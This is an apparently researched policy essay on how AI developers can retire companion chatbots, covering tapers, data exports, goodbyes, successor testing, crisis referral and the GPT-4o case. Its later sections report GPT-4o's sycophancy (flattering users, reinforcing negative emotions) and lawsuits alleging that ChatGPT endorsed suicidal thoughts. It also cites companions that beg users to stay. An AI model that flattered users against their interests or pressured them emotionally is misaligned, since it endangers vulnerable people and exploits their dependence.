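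Compulsory tapers also face the strong objection that they limit users' choices. Users who keep full access until the last day can still cut down on their own if they want to. With the same notice and end date, a compulsory taper only takes away time that people could have used to finish a book or say what they wanted to say. Patients coming off a drug need someone to plan their doses because the last few milligrams have a much larger effect than they would guess, but nobody has found anything similar for chatbots. Developers should therefore offer a taper but not require it, unless the model is doing harm.

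### Character.AI's limit for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with its characters, to users under 18 by 25 November, 27 days later. Until then it limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and said it would lower the limit as the date approached.

A limit of this kind is a taper only for heavy users. A teenager who chatted for four hours a day lost half of that at once. One who chatted for an hour a day would not have noticed the two-hour limit, so the end may have come almost as suddenly for her as it would have without any steps. To reduce everyone's use gradually, the company would have had to set each person's limits as a share of their normal use.

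There is little evidence about how the withdrawal affected users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who considered the ban necessary, report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Do and colleagues include the restrictions in their list of disruptions but give no separate estimate of their effect. Their method is poorly suited to producing one, because it assumes that each disruption began on a single day. Their two weeks of data, counted from the announcement, ended on 12 November, before the chats closed. The Reddit communities they studied also include adults, who kept their access. No published study seems to have followed the teenagers or compared them with others who lost access all at once.

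### Has anyone compared gradual with sudden withdrawal?

No study appears to have compared gradual with sudden withdrawal of a chatbot. The closest is *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 people interacted with an AI companion that ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, and especially less sadness. The benefit seemed larger among people who had bonded more strongly with the companion. But splitting 26 people by warning and by strength of bond leaves six or seven in each group, and a companion someone has just met in an experiment is a poor substitute for one they have known for a year.

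Do and colleagues have weaker evidence that points the same way. When companies had not properly explained a change in advance, expressions of depression jumped no more on the first day than they did for other events. Their odds then rose by about 1.4% a day relative to those events, or roughly 20% over two weeks. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with no difference.

Both findings support telling people beforehand, which a company can do with or without a taper. A taper may have a drawback. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change could be reversed got stuck in cycles of trying to fix their companion. If access shrinks slowly and the company keeps adjusting the schedule, some people will spend the three months hoping it will cancel the retirement.

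### A 90-day phase-out

This plan is for an ordinary retirement, in which the old model is not harming its users. On the first day, the company announces the last day and lets each user either keep full access for all 90 days or follow a schedule that moves them to the successor one evening at a time. The novelist would probably keep full access and write as fast as she can. The isolated man might choose the schedule below.

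| Days | Evenings a week with the old model | Evenings with the successor or other company |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 7 | 0 |
| 16–30 | 5 | 2 |
| 31–45 | 4 | 3 |
| 46–60 | 3 | 4 |
| 61–75 | 2 | 5 |
| 76–90 | 1 | 6 |
| From 91 | 0 | 7 |

After the second fortnight the steps are equal, because there is no evidence for any other pattern. Under this schedule he spends about 47 evenings with the old model instead of 90, but he finds out in the third week whether he can talk to the successor, when there is still plenty of time to do something about it. The schedule isn't enforced, so he can open the old model on any evening he wants.

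Once a week the app asks how he has been feeling compared with the week before, with five answers from "a lot better" to "a lot worse". ANTLER asked patients a similar question. After 12 weeks, 44% of those who had stopped their antidepressant felt worse, but so did 21% of those still taking it. A single bad answer is therefore weak evidence that the withdrawal is harming him. If people had a 21% chance of feeling worse each week for reasons unrelated to the model, 94% would report it at least once in 12 weeks, and about 35% would report it two weeks in a row.

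The company can allow for this by making the mild responses easy to trigger and the strong ones harder:

- **Hold.** If he feels worse two weeks running, or goes back to the old model on more than two of the successor's evenings in a week, he stays at the current step for another 15 days. Many of these holds will be unnecessary, but they do little damage.
- **Step back.** If he feels a lot worse, he returns to the previous step, and the company offers to put him in touch with a trained person.
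- **Stop.** If he is still worse after two holds, the reductions end. He keeps the old model until an alternative is working, and somebody independent reviews the arrangement every 90 days.
- **Speed up.** He can move ahead or finish early whenever he likes.
- **Postpone for everyone.** If the share of users who feel a lot worse doubles from its level in the first 15 days, the company delays the last day and finds out why.

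Answering the question is voluntary, and none of these rules requires anyone to read his conversations. The company should tell him that the rules can change his timetable but will not prevent the model's retirement. Otherwise the extensions would encourage the false hope that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe. The independent review limits how much extra time anyone could gain by exaggerating distress.

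Two holds would take the isolated man to day 120, so the company has to keep the model running for a small group after everyone else has left. If 5,000 of its 100,000 daily users are dependent and one in ten of those needs extra time, serving these 500 people would cost about $130,000 a month, based on the earlier estimates.

### A trial of gradual and sudden endings

A developer could test this plan the next time it retires a model. It would invite adult users who rely on the model and randomly split those who agree into two groups. One group would keep full access until day 90, while the other would follow the schedule. Both would have the same notice, the same successor and the same right to extra time if they got worse. The test should not include a group that loses access without warning, because there is no good reason to do that to anyone.

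The antidepressant evidence suggests that support may matter at least as much as pace, so the trial should test both. Half of each group would also have a weekly call with a trained supporter, making four groups in total. The researchers could then use data from all participants to measure the effect of pace and the effect of support.

The result could depend on when researchers measure distress. Suppose people on the gradual route feel 2 points worse than usual on a distress scale for 60 days, while people who lose the model all at once feel 6 points worse for 15 days. A survey in the week after day 90 would find the gradual group much less distressed. But its total distress over the whole period would be higher, at 120 point-days against 90. The main outcome should therefore be average distress from the announcement until three months after the last day, with a survey every two weeks. The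 researchers should also record whether people finished their work, how often they saw others, and whether they moved to another companion.

The trial would need about 392 people on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but worth knowing about. If a fifth dropped out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, it would have to recruit 980 people in all, about 1% of the users of a model with 100,000 daily users. Detecting rare harms would take far more people. For a rise in serious crises from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 on each route, so several companies might have to run the same trial and pool their data.

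Participants would know which route they were on, and those who expected to hate it might report hating it for that reason. The people who analyse the results should not know who took which route. A university should run the trial and publish the results whatever they are. An independent committee should review the results as they come in and be able to stop either route. People who are sure which route they need should be free to take it outside the trial, as Ostuzzi and colleagues allow for patients who have repeatedly failed with one kind of taper. If the two routes work equally well, the developer should leave access unchanged until the last day, because that takes less away from users.

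## Helping users through the change

A user can have three months' notice and still not know how to save two years of conversations, or whom to talk to once the model is gone. Transition support is the help a company gives with such problems around a retirement. It includes, in roughly the order users meet it, an explanation, a copy of their data, a chance to say goodbye, a successor, other people to talk to, emergency help and some follow-up. Researchers have tested almost none of this on people who were losing a chatbot. The best hint that it matters is Do and colleagues' Reddit study, in which loneliness rose more when companies gave no practical help.

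### The Doubao and Qwen closures

Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are general assistants. Until July 2026 both also let people build "agents", characters with their own personality and history. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* puts Doubao's monthly users in May at 382 million and Qwen's at 167 million. Neither company has said how many of those users had a companion.

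On 3 July, ByteDance announced that Doubao's agents would stop on 15 July, the day China's new rules on companion services took effect (IT之家, *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份*, 2026). Within a day, Alibaba announced that Qwen's humanlike and user-built agents would shut down on 10 July and the rest on 15 July (羊城晚报, *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线*, 2026). Doubao users therefore had 12 days' notice, and users of the first Qwen agents to close had about six, although both companies had known since April when the rules would start.

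After Qwen's service stopped completely, users could no longer open a character's settings or their old conversations. The notice had advised them to copy or export important conversations beforehand, so The Next Web's claim that Qwen gave its users nothing is slightly harsh. Doubao kept a read-only archive until 15 October and directed people to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app.

Reports differ on how much users could transfer to Maoxiang. ByteDance's notice offered it only as a place to create new agents. 虎嗅网's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) reports that some data could move, but not a character's memory of past conversations. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), based on interviews with more than ten users, describes people picking out messages by hand to import. Xiaojing, a graduate student who had talked to the same video game character for 673 days, could not do even that because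 another user had created the character.

Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her companion on an app that closed, said in Fu's *‘I still miss him’* (2026) that the replacement was just not the same. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that users doubted their characters would survive the move because the two apps' servers aren't connected. Others disliked the replacement app, Maoxiang. One person gave up on it because of the advertisements and because her "energy" ran out after 15 to 20 minutes of chat. She then had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan (under $4) a month. A complete transfer of memories would have kept the characters intact but would not have removed the advertisements or chat limits.

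### Telling users whether the end is final

Developers should tell users what is ending, why, and whether it might come back. In its notice, ByteDance cited a product adjustment. Qwen attributed the 10 July closure to upgrades and maintenance, a phrase companies normally use when a service will return.

A ByteDance employee was more candid, telling reporters in an article carried by 虎嗅网 that the new rules were the direct cause. The employee said Doubao could not check so many user-made characters, because people were starting romances even with agents built for language practice. Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reported that users were asking why the companies didn't verify ages or charge for access instead of closing everything. The employee's explanation would have answered them. In mid-August, 冷杉RECORD reported that the companies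 had still not publicly responded to the protests. Supposed insiders were telling people that the closure was temporary, and some users refused to move their data.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab give reason to think such rumours do harm. In January 2026 they collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums on AI characters and companions. Removing deleted and empty posts left 307,717, about 84% of them from the Character.AI forum. The two lead researchers read a random 500 and found that a tenth discussed an ending, whether caused by a company or the user. They then used GPT-5-mini to search the whole collection, and it flagged 86,551 posts as possibly relevant. In a check against the 500 posts, it missed nine of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly included 27 others. The team read posts closely until two rounds in a row produced no new themes, and based its conclusions on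 the roughly 800 it had read.

Many users saw their companion as separate from the company's software, so when the model changed they pictured a friend trapped behind it. Those who believed they could get the companion back kept trying to repair it. One user kept loading an archive of letters and memories into the chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Those who believed the loss was final wrote more about what the relationship had meant and about moving on. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed the most closure, even when the decision hurt.

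The pattern is plausible, but the way people use forums may exaggerate it. People have more reason to post when they want a repair than after they have found one. Those who chose to leave may also have already been ready to, in which case the choice didn't produce the closure. The researchers saw single posts and did not follow anyone from loss to recovery.

An unclear ending has no obvious benefit for users, but a company may not know whether a model will return. Anthropic tells users that it hopes "someday" to make past models available again. This reflects its plans but could keep some people waiting for years. A clearer message would be: "We have kept this model's weights, but we have no date for bringing it back, so please don't plan on its return. If that changes, we will write to you."

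### What an export can and cannot carry

Some people want to export their conversations as a keepsake, as they might keep letters, and the text is enough for that. Rebuilding a character in another app is much harder because the character's replies also depended on a model and hidden instructions that the user never had.

| What the user had | What an export can carry | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
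| Conversations | The full text, with dates | The new model reads only part of a long history at once |
| Saved notes | A list of facts and preferences | The new app may use them at different moments |
| The character's description | The user's own wording | Another model interprets the same words differently |
| Voice | Recordings, if the app saved them | The new app may not be able to reproduce it |
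| The product's habits, such as knowing the time | Nothing | The new app has its own habits |
| The model's manner | Examples of it | The new model can only imitate them |

Yezi, one of the women in 冷杉RECORD's report, had modelled her companion on a former boyfriend. The day after the notice, she paid to extract 35,000 messages, then condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and gave these to a model in another role-play app. The new version had lost its sense of time, so it couldn't tell her to go to bed, and it no longer seemed to have a life of its own to talk about. She was still happy to have it. A woman interviewed by Sixth Tone had also exchanged over 35,000 messages with a copy of her ex-boyfriend. She tried Maoxiang and then a paid replacement elsewhere, but neither felt the same. The two reports may describe the same woman a few weeks apart, in which case her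 relief did not last.

A 5,000-word summary of Li's 700,000-word history would keep less than 1% of it. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details made the character distinctive.

Doubao also made saving the text laborious. It had no button for exporting everything, and suggested taking screenshots or sharing selected messages as text. At two seconds a message, selecting 35,000 messages takes more than 19 hours. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free export tool, and dozens of people reported reviving their characters with it. If a student could write one in time, ByteDance could have too, and users would not have had to trust a stranger's program with their private conversations.

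A user can get a good export with one request. It includes their chats, saved notes, and any instructions they wrote, in one format that people can read and another that software can import.

Exports carry risks too. Other people who use the same computer may be able to read the file, and uploading it to a new app gives a second company the user's secrets. An archive can also prolong the cycle of repairs that the MIT researchers describe. That is a poor reason to withhold it, because the same file lets another person remember in peace, and the company can't tell in advance how each person will use it. The novelist needs her archive because the passages she and GPT-4o revised together are the best material for teaching another model her narrator's voice.

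### Saying goodbye

Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, knew the shutdown date but had been too busy to think about it. On the last evening, her companion asked for her beef stew, and she replied that it should wait for her to get home. The app showed a notice that the agent no longer existed and her message could not be sent. Yezi had prepared her own ending by travelling the world with her companion in text for nearly two weeks, visiting Norway's fjords and seeing the lions in Kenya.

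A goodbye lets people say what they want to while the model can still reply. The evidence that this helps is thin, consisting of the self-chosen endings in the MIT study and an experiment by Kim and colleagues with 26 people, in which a warning reduced sadness. Although users can't choose whether a retiring model ends, the company can let them choose when to have their last conversation. It can also offer to close the character afterwards so they don't feel they have to keep coming back until the final day.

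Companies can test for some of the ways a farewell can go wrong. A companion that begs the user to stay, as characters in some apps did in De Freitas's audit, would make the ending worse. OpenAI sends some emotional ChatGPT messages to a different model, so another model might answer a user's tearful goodbye to the old one.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings, together with theories of grief and motivation, into four design principles:

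- **Closure.** Make the ending explicit, and let the user take part in it.
- **Restoration.** Leave room both for mourning and for getting on with life.
- **Practice.** Present role-play as a rehearsal for talking to people, and mark it clearly as fiction.
- **Relatedness.** Guide users towards friends, family and other people.

They also designed sample screens on which the companion is a cloud, which everyone expects to disperse. At the end, the companion tells the user that the skills they practised together "leave with you, not with me".

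Nobody has tested whether these designs reduce distress or help people make friends. Developers can apply closure and restoration once a retirement is under way, but they have to build practice and relatedness into the product from the start. Someone who has just lost a companion against his will may find a cheerful list of his social achievements insulting. A prompt to message a friend only makes sense if he has one, and the researchers acknowledge that some users don't.

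Psychotherapists have more experience of deliberately ending close relationships. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, they should stop when a client no longer needs therapy, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Before stopping, they normally discuss the ending with the client and suggest other providers where appropriate. They must also make reasonable plans for interruptions such as their own illness or retirement. Therapists don't have to continue forever, but American courts can hold them liable for abandonment if they drop a patient who still needs care without reasonable notice or a chance to find someone else.

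A model's retirement most resembles the case of a therapist who stops work for her own reasons. She would tell clients early, review what had helped them, talk about how they felt and arrange for someone to take over. A company can do most of this, but it lacks the knowledge of each client that lets her judge who can manage with a letter and who needs several more sessions. It also hasn't accepted most users as patients, so the rules on abandonment don't bind it directly, though they are still a reasonable guide for someone like the isolated man. The useful parts for him are a conversation about what the nightly talks did for him and an introduction to a person who will still be available after the model is retired.

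### Testing the successor

After Claude Sonnet 3.6's request, Anthropic published guidance advising users to try newer models as soon as they hear of a retirement, and to compare old and new side by side on the same prompts. Users can also turn on memory, let Claude search their past chats, and set up a project, a workspace with its own instructions and background documents. Anthropic encourages them to explore what the new model does better and reminds them that it has deprecated most models about a year after release.

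This suits the novelist, who can give both models the same chapter. But it leaves the work to users, and anyone who finds the page after the retirement cannot follow its best advice, because the old model is no longer available to compare. The page does not cover saving conversations, saying goodbye or finding human help.

Users are better at judging whether a successor feels right than whether it is safe. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis cannot assess whether the model has detected the crisis. Their comparison of GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows how far users' impressions can differ from test scores.

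The three models' empathy scores differed so little that chance could explain the gaps, although campaigners said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Based on the published averages and their spread, GPT-5-mini's true score is probably between about 0.1 points below GPT-4o's and 0.3 points above it on a ten-point scale.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users had occasional moments of striking understanding and remembered them. The idea is interesting but weakly supported. GPT-4o's empathy scores were only slightly more spread out than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini, which varied most, has no comparable following. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, but they didn't ask any users what they remembered. Users may have meant something else by "empathy", such as a familiar rhythm or a shared joke, which the scale doesn't measure.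 The researchers also didn't test GPT-5.2, which most ChatGPT users had moved to by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

A company shouldn't use a replacement model's good empathy score to tell users they are imagining the loss. An executive quoted by 虎嗅网 said some AI companion companies had switched to a more capable model and then faced crowds of angry users who felt their character was no longer the same person.

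The scores are more useful for finding dangers that an average doesn't show. In one scripted conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, although its average for the whole conversation was 6.76. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. When a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, GPT-4o scored higher for the safety of its advice, averaging 7.58 to GPT-5-mini's 6.46.

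Keeman and Keeman want developers to test for psychological safety whenever they replace a model. Developers should measure the worst moment in each conversation as well as the average, and repeat the test many times. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 20, five runs will miss the failure 77% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers should test the successor inside the real product, with saved notes and a long history, because that is how dependent users will use it.

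Users can help test whether the successor matches the old model's manner. With their permission, the developer could take a few of their old conversations, generate the next reply with both models, and ask which reply they prefer and why, without saying which model wrote each. If most users can't tell the two apart, the successor probably does match, at least in short exchanges. If they can, the developer can use their reasons to decide what to adjust. Anthropic tells API customers to test replacements well before the retirement date, and people who use the app need that time too.

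### Support from other people

The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that attachment to a chatbot is unsurprising, since people also form strong feelings for cars and houses. Families aren't always as accepting, and one person interviewed by 冷杉RECORD said her mother thought she was delusional. Many campaigners publicly denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their digital property. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. The evidence doesn't establish that recovery requires this, but the stigma helps explain why users look for others who have had the same loss.

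A group of users can offer that acknowledgement, along with practical advice like Xue's export guide. It can also spread false hope, as the rumours about Doubao did, and members may encourage each other to keep attempting repairs. A company could host a forum for adult users for three months, with moderators who know the facts and can correct a rumour the same day. The company should invite everyone who used the model, because an invitation addressed to "attached users" would put off the people it was meant for.

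Some users will need support from a trained person. The antidepressant trials suggest that psychological support may help people through withdrawal, though nobody has tested this with chatbots. The cost is manageable if the group is small. If 500 people each want a half-hour call every week for 12 weeks, the calls will take 3,000 hours, which is the work of about 13 people who each spend 20 hours a week on the phone. The supporters should not try to sell users the successor model, and the company should keep the supporters' notes out of its product data.

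### Referral in a crisis

Zhanwei had spent three days perfecting her companion's voice when she created it. After a relative died and she had settled the family's affairs, she opened the app to talk to the companion about the death and learned that the service had closed three days earlier.

Crisis referral is meant to connect someone in immediate danger with a person who can help. Companies usually build it into conversations, and the new Chinese rules require a human to take over when a user shows signs of self-harm. But once a company shuts down a companion, it can no longer notice those signs in conversation, so the page that tells users the model has gone should offer a local helpline and a way to reach the company's support staff.

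Some users would need crisis support even if the retirement distressed nobody. OpenAI's data indicate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of an acute crisis. At that rate, a model with 100,000 users would have about 70 such people. The company should make arrangements with helplines before it announces the retirement and pay for the extra calls.

A referral can fail for simple reasons, such as a number that works only in another country or a line that closes at night. If the successor model repeats the same helpline message whenever users mention sadness, they may learn to hide what they feel. It is better to give the number once, keep the conversation going, and offer to have a trained person stay on the line until the helpline answers.

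### What to watch in the following weeks

In the Reddit data, several effects of a disruption weakened within two weeks, but some people take longer to recover. A month after her companion disappeared, Cheng Yu was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. A company should contact users who have agreed to follow-up roughly one, four and 12 weeks after the model's last day, and ask the same short questions it asked before the announcement.

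| Sign | What it may mean | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many exports fail or arrive incomplete | People will lose what they tried to save | Repair the tool, and keep the archive open for a month after it works |
| Users keep asking when the model will return | They think the ending is reversible | State again what is final, and offer a call |
| Ratings of the successor fall below those in the blind test | It does worse in real use than in short tests | Adjust its tone or memory, or offer another model |
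| The successor misses a crisis | The safety test was too narrow | Send similar conversations to a safer model at once, and test again |
| Twice as many users as before say they feel "a lot worse" | The retirement is harming people | Add support staff, and reopen the old model for those affected |
| Daily users disappear | They may have recovered, or be in trouble | Send one message offering help, without urging them to come back |

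The last sign, that a user has stopped returning, is the easiest to misread. He may have stopped because he now sees friends in the evening, which is a good outcome, but a company that measures success by how many people return will treat every departure as a failure. The company can only know why he left if he tells them, and the users who are worst off may be the least likely to answer.

If 400 people answer each survey and the number who feel a lot worse rises from 20 (5%) to 40 (10%), the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Rare events need a different rule, so one credible report that a user attempted suicide after the change should start a review the same day, regardless of the averages.

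## When the model is retired because it harms people

A developer may retire a model, or cut off one group of users, because it judges continued use harmful. The users who would suffer most from losing the model may also be the ones it is harming most. For example, a man who talks to a model for four hours every night will miss it badly, but if the model tends to agree with whatever he believes, he has also had more of that agreement than almost anyone else. Retiring the model gradually, out of consideration for him, would soften the loss but prolong the harm.

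### The safety case against GPT-4o

The main complaint about GPT-4o is sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. It was most obvious after an update on 25 April 2025. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and make them rely on the model too much. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

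That update lasted only a few days, so it is weak evidence about the versions people used for the rest of GPT-4o's time as the default. Comparisons with later models are more useful. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave inadequate responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, and that it was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A 25% fall could mean that 40 failures in every 100 conversations became 30, which would be much more alarming than if 4 became 3.

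Keeman and Keeman also found that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at recognising crises, but not less safe overall. In their mental health conversations, GPT-4o averaged 8.03 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, compared with 8.95 for GPT-5-mini. Across all the conversations, GPT-4o's crisis scores also varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's. But GPT-4o gave safer advice, which partly made up for the crises it missed. When Keeman and Keeman combined six measures into one score, giving the most weight to crises, GPT-4o got 9.07 and GPT-5-mini 9.20, a difference that chance could explain.

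OpenAI has published scores for emotional reliance, but they compare two versions of GPT-5. On test conversations that don't represent ordinary traffic, the August 2025 version scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976, where higher is better (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. So when OpenAI moved people from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August, it moved them to a model that still handled emotional reliance badly, according to the company's later tests.

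### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve suits against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o.

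One of the later complaints concerns Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40 in October 2025. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes the conversations that his mother, Stephanie Gray, submitted to the court. Gordon called ChatGPT "Juniper", and it told him, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise". Only OpenAI could have kept that promise, but the company had never made such a commitment. Gray blames the model's excessive sycophancy, its humanlike manner and a memory that created a deeper intimacy. Campaigners who wanted GPT-4o back were often asking for the same humanlike manner and memory.

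OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025, it told the court in a case over a California teenager's suicide that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

The litigation has grown quickly but is still at an early stage. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told Judge Ethan Schulman that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the cases to last for years. Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

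States have sued too, with Florida filing in June and eight more filing separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to build dependency.

No court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o caused any of these deaths. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible. One is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

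Even if the plaintiffs win, their cases won't show how often the model harmed people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives OpenAI's rough estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That is about 1.2 million of 800 million users, and many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the number of deaths would change by about 720 a year, and nobody could tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether it had risen or fallen.

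A developer can't wait for that kind of proof. It already knows that the model misses crises more often than its successor and has a documented tendency to flatter, and it has detailed complaints from grieving families. This evidence justifies moving people to something safer, but it doesn't show that every week of delay causes deaths.

### Whether OpenAI should have mentioned safety

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it cited improved successors and low usage. In the same notice, it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in newer models. The notice did not mention OpenAI's finding, published five months earlier, that GPT-4o performed worse than GPT-5 in mental health emergencies.

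The reasons OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-4o may have been the real ones. No public evidence shows that safety drove the decision, and OpenAI left versions of the model running in the API. That would be odd if it thought the model too dangerous to offer, although businesses that use the API can add their own safeguards. The timing is hard to defend either way. OpenAI had a safety reason for giving only fifteen days' notice only if GPT-4o was seriously dangerous, and in that case it needed a good reason for having sold access to the model for the previous six months.

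Companies have a legal motive not to describe a retirement as a safety measure. California courts don't normally let plaintiffs use a later safety fix to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from fixing things. But since a 1974 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, plaintiffs have been able to use such evidence in strict product liability cases, which require proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Calling a retirement a safety measure may therefore help people who are suing the company.

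Developers may also withhold the reason for a retirement out of kindness, since someone who has confided in a model for a year may feel frightened or ashamed if its maker suddenly calls it dangerous. This is a reason to choose the words carefully, but not to leave out the information, because users will act on what they know. Those who were rebuilding their companions through the API most needed to know that the model sometimes missed signs of a crisis.

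A fair test of whether to mention a reason is whether the company would have made the same decision on the same date without it. If safety changed the decision or the date, the notice should state that. If it changed neither, the company should still publish any important safety comparison it has, so that people can decide whether to look for the old model elsewhere. OpenAI could have written something like this:

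> We are retiring GPT-4o mainly because few people use it. In our tests, it responded badly to mental health emergencies more often than GPT-5 did. We don't know whether it has harmed you, and many people found it helpful. If you plan to keep using it through another service, we ask you not to rely on it in a crisis.

### What doctors do with a harmful treatment

The rules on post-trial access don't require a sponsor to supply an unsafe drug, even to a patient who wants it, but the patient still needs care.

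Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, shows how doctors have handled a treatment that both helped and endangered patients. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005 after patients in trials developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Other patients, whose illness the drug had slowed, asked for it back. In June 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed its return on condition that patients join a programme that monitors them for the infection. Doctors also monitor patients who stop taking the drug, because the infection can appear months later and multiple sclerosis can return strongly once the drug wears off.

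The regulator could weigh the risks because the infection hardly ever occurs in people with healthy immune systems, so a few cases were enough to implicate the drug. Suicide and delusions are far more common, so a few cases aren't enough to implicate a chatbot. A developer also has no regulator or monitoring committee to tell it when the danger is too great. As with the drug, a developer that withdraws a model should keep looking after the people who used it. Someone who loses a model because it was harming him needs more follow-up than someone who loses it because it was expensive to run, since he may already be unwell when it ends.

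### Four ways to respond

| Response | Harm from continued use | Harm from the loss | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for everyone at once | Ends | Greatest, because nobody can prepare | That the model is dangerous |
| Stop for a vulnerable group | Ends for that group only | Falls on that group | Who belongs to it |
| Short phase-out with supervision | Continues, at a lower rate if the supervision works | Smaller, because people have time and help | Who needs help |
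| Repair the model in place | Falls if the repair works | Depends on how much the model's character changes | What causes the harm |

OpenAI's reversal of the April 2025 update was close to an immediate stop, and it was right. The update was three days old, so users had little time to grow attached to it, and the earlier version could replace it. Immediately withdrawing a model that people have used for a year is much harder on them, but it makes sense when the harm is severe, the evidence is good, and the developer has no quick way to reduce the danger.

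Withdrawing a model from one group works best when the group is easy to define, as when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. By January 2026, OpenAI had a system in most markets for predicting which users were under 18, so it could have withdrawn GPT-4o from them first. Adults in distress are much harder to identify reliably, and cutting off everyone who mentions despair would teach users to hide it. It would also suddenly take the model away from the people least able to bear losing it.

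During a supervised phase-out, the developer closes the model to new users immediately and keeps it available to existing ones for perhaps two weeks. It sends dangerous conversations to a safer model and offers each person a call with a trained supporter. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes a planned feature that could notify someone when a ChatGPT user may need more support. Before losing the model, a user could choose a friend to receive such notifications. The developer shouldn't force anyone to cut down in steps, because patients whose doctors reduced their opioid doses had a higher rate of crises. The weakness of a phase-out is that the company keeps supplying a product it believes to be harmful, so the phase-out needs a firm end date.

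Repairing a model is attractive because people keep most of what they had. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's default model, and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. That is a large improvement in about two months, although OpenAI set the standards and published the results itself.

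OpenAI made that repair to GPT-5, but for subscribers who still used GPT-4o, it relied on rerouting their sensitive messages. Repairing GPT-4o might have failed anyway. If people loved the model partly because it always took their side, a version that sometimes disagreed would have felt like a different companion, as Replika did after Luka removed a single feature.

OpenAI has also tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a danger that becomes clear only over time. In everyday chats, the company's testers had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that a developer can sometimes make a model safer in a crisis without changing its character the rest of the time, though an average preference is weak evidence of what someone who knows one model's manner intimately would notice.

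A developer should therefore try a repair first if it knows what is causing the harm and can fix it within days. Otherwise, minors should lose access immediately and adults should get a short, supervised phase-out. The developer should cut off everyone immediately only if even two more weeks of use would do more damage than the shock of losing the model.

### When other people are in danger

All of this concerns harm to the user. An adult can accept some risk to himself, as mountaineers do, and his wish to keep the model deserves weight even if others think him unwise. But he cannot accept risk on behalf of other people whom the model might harm.

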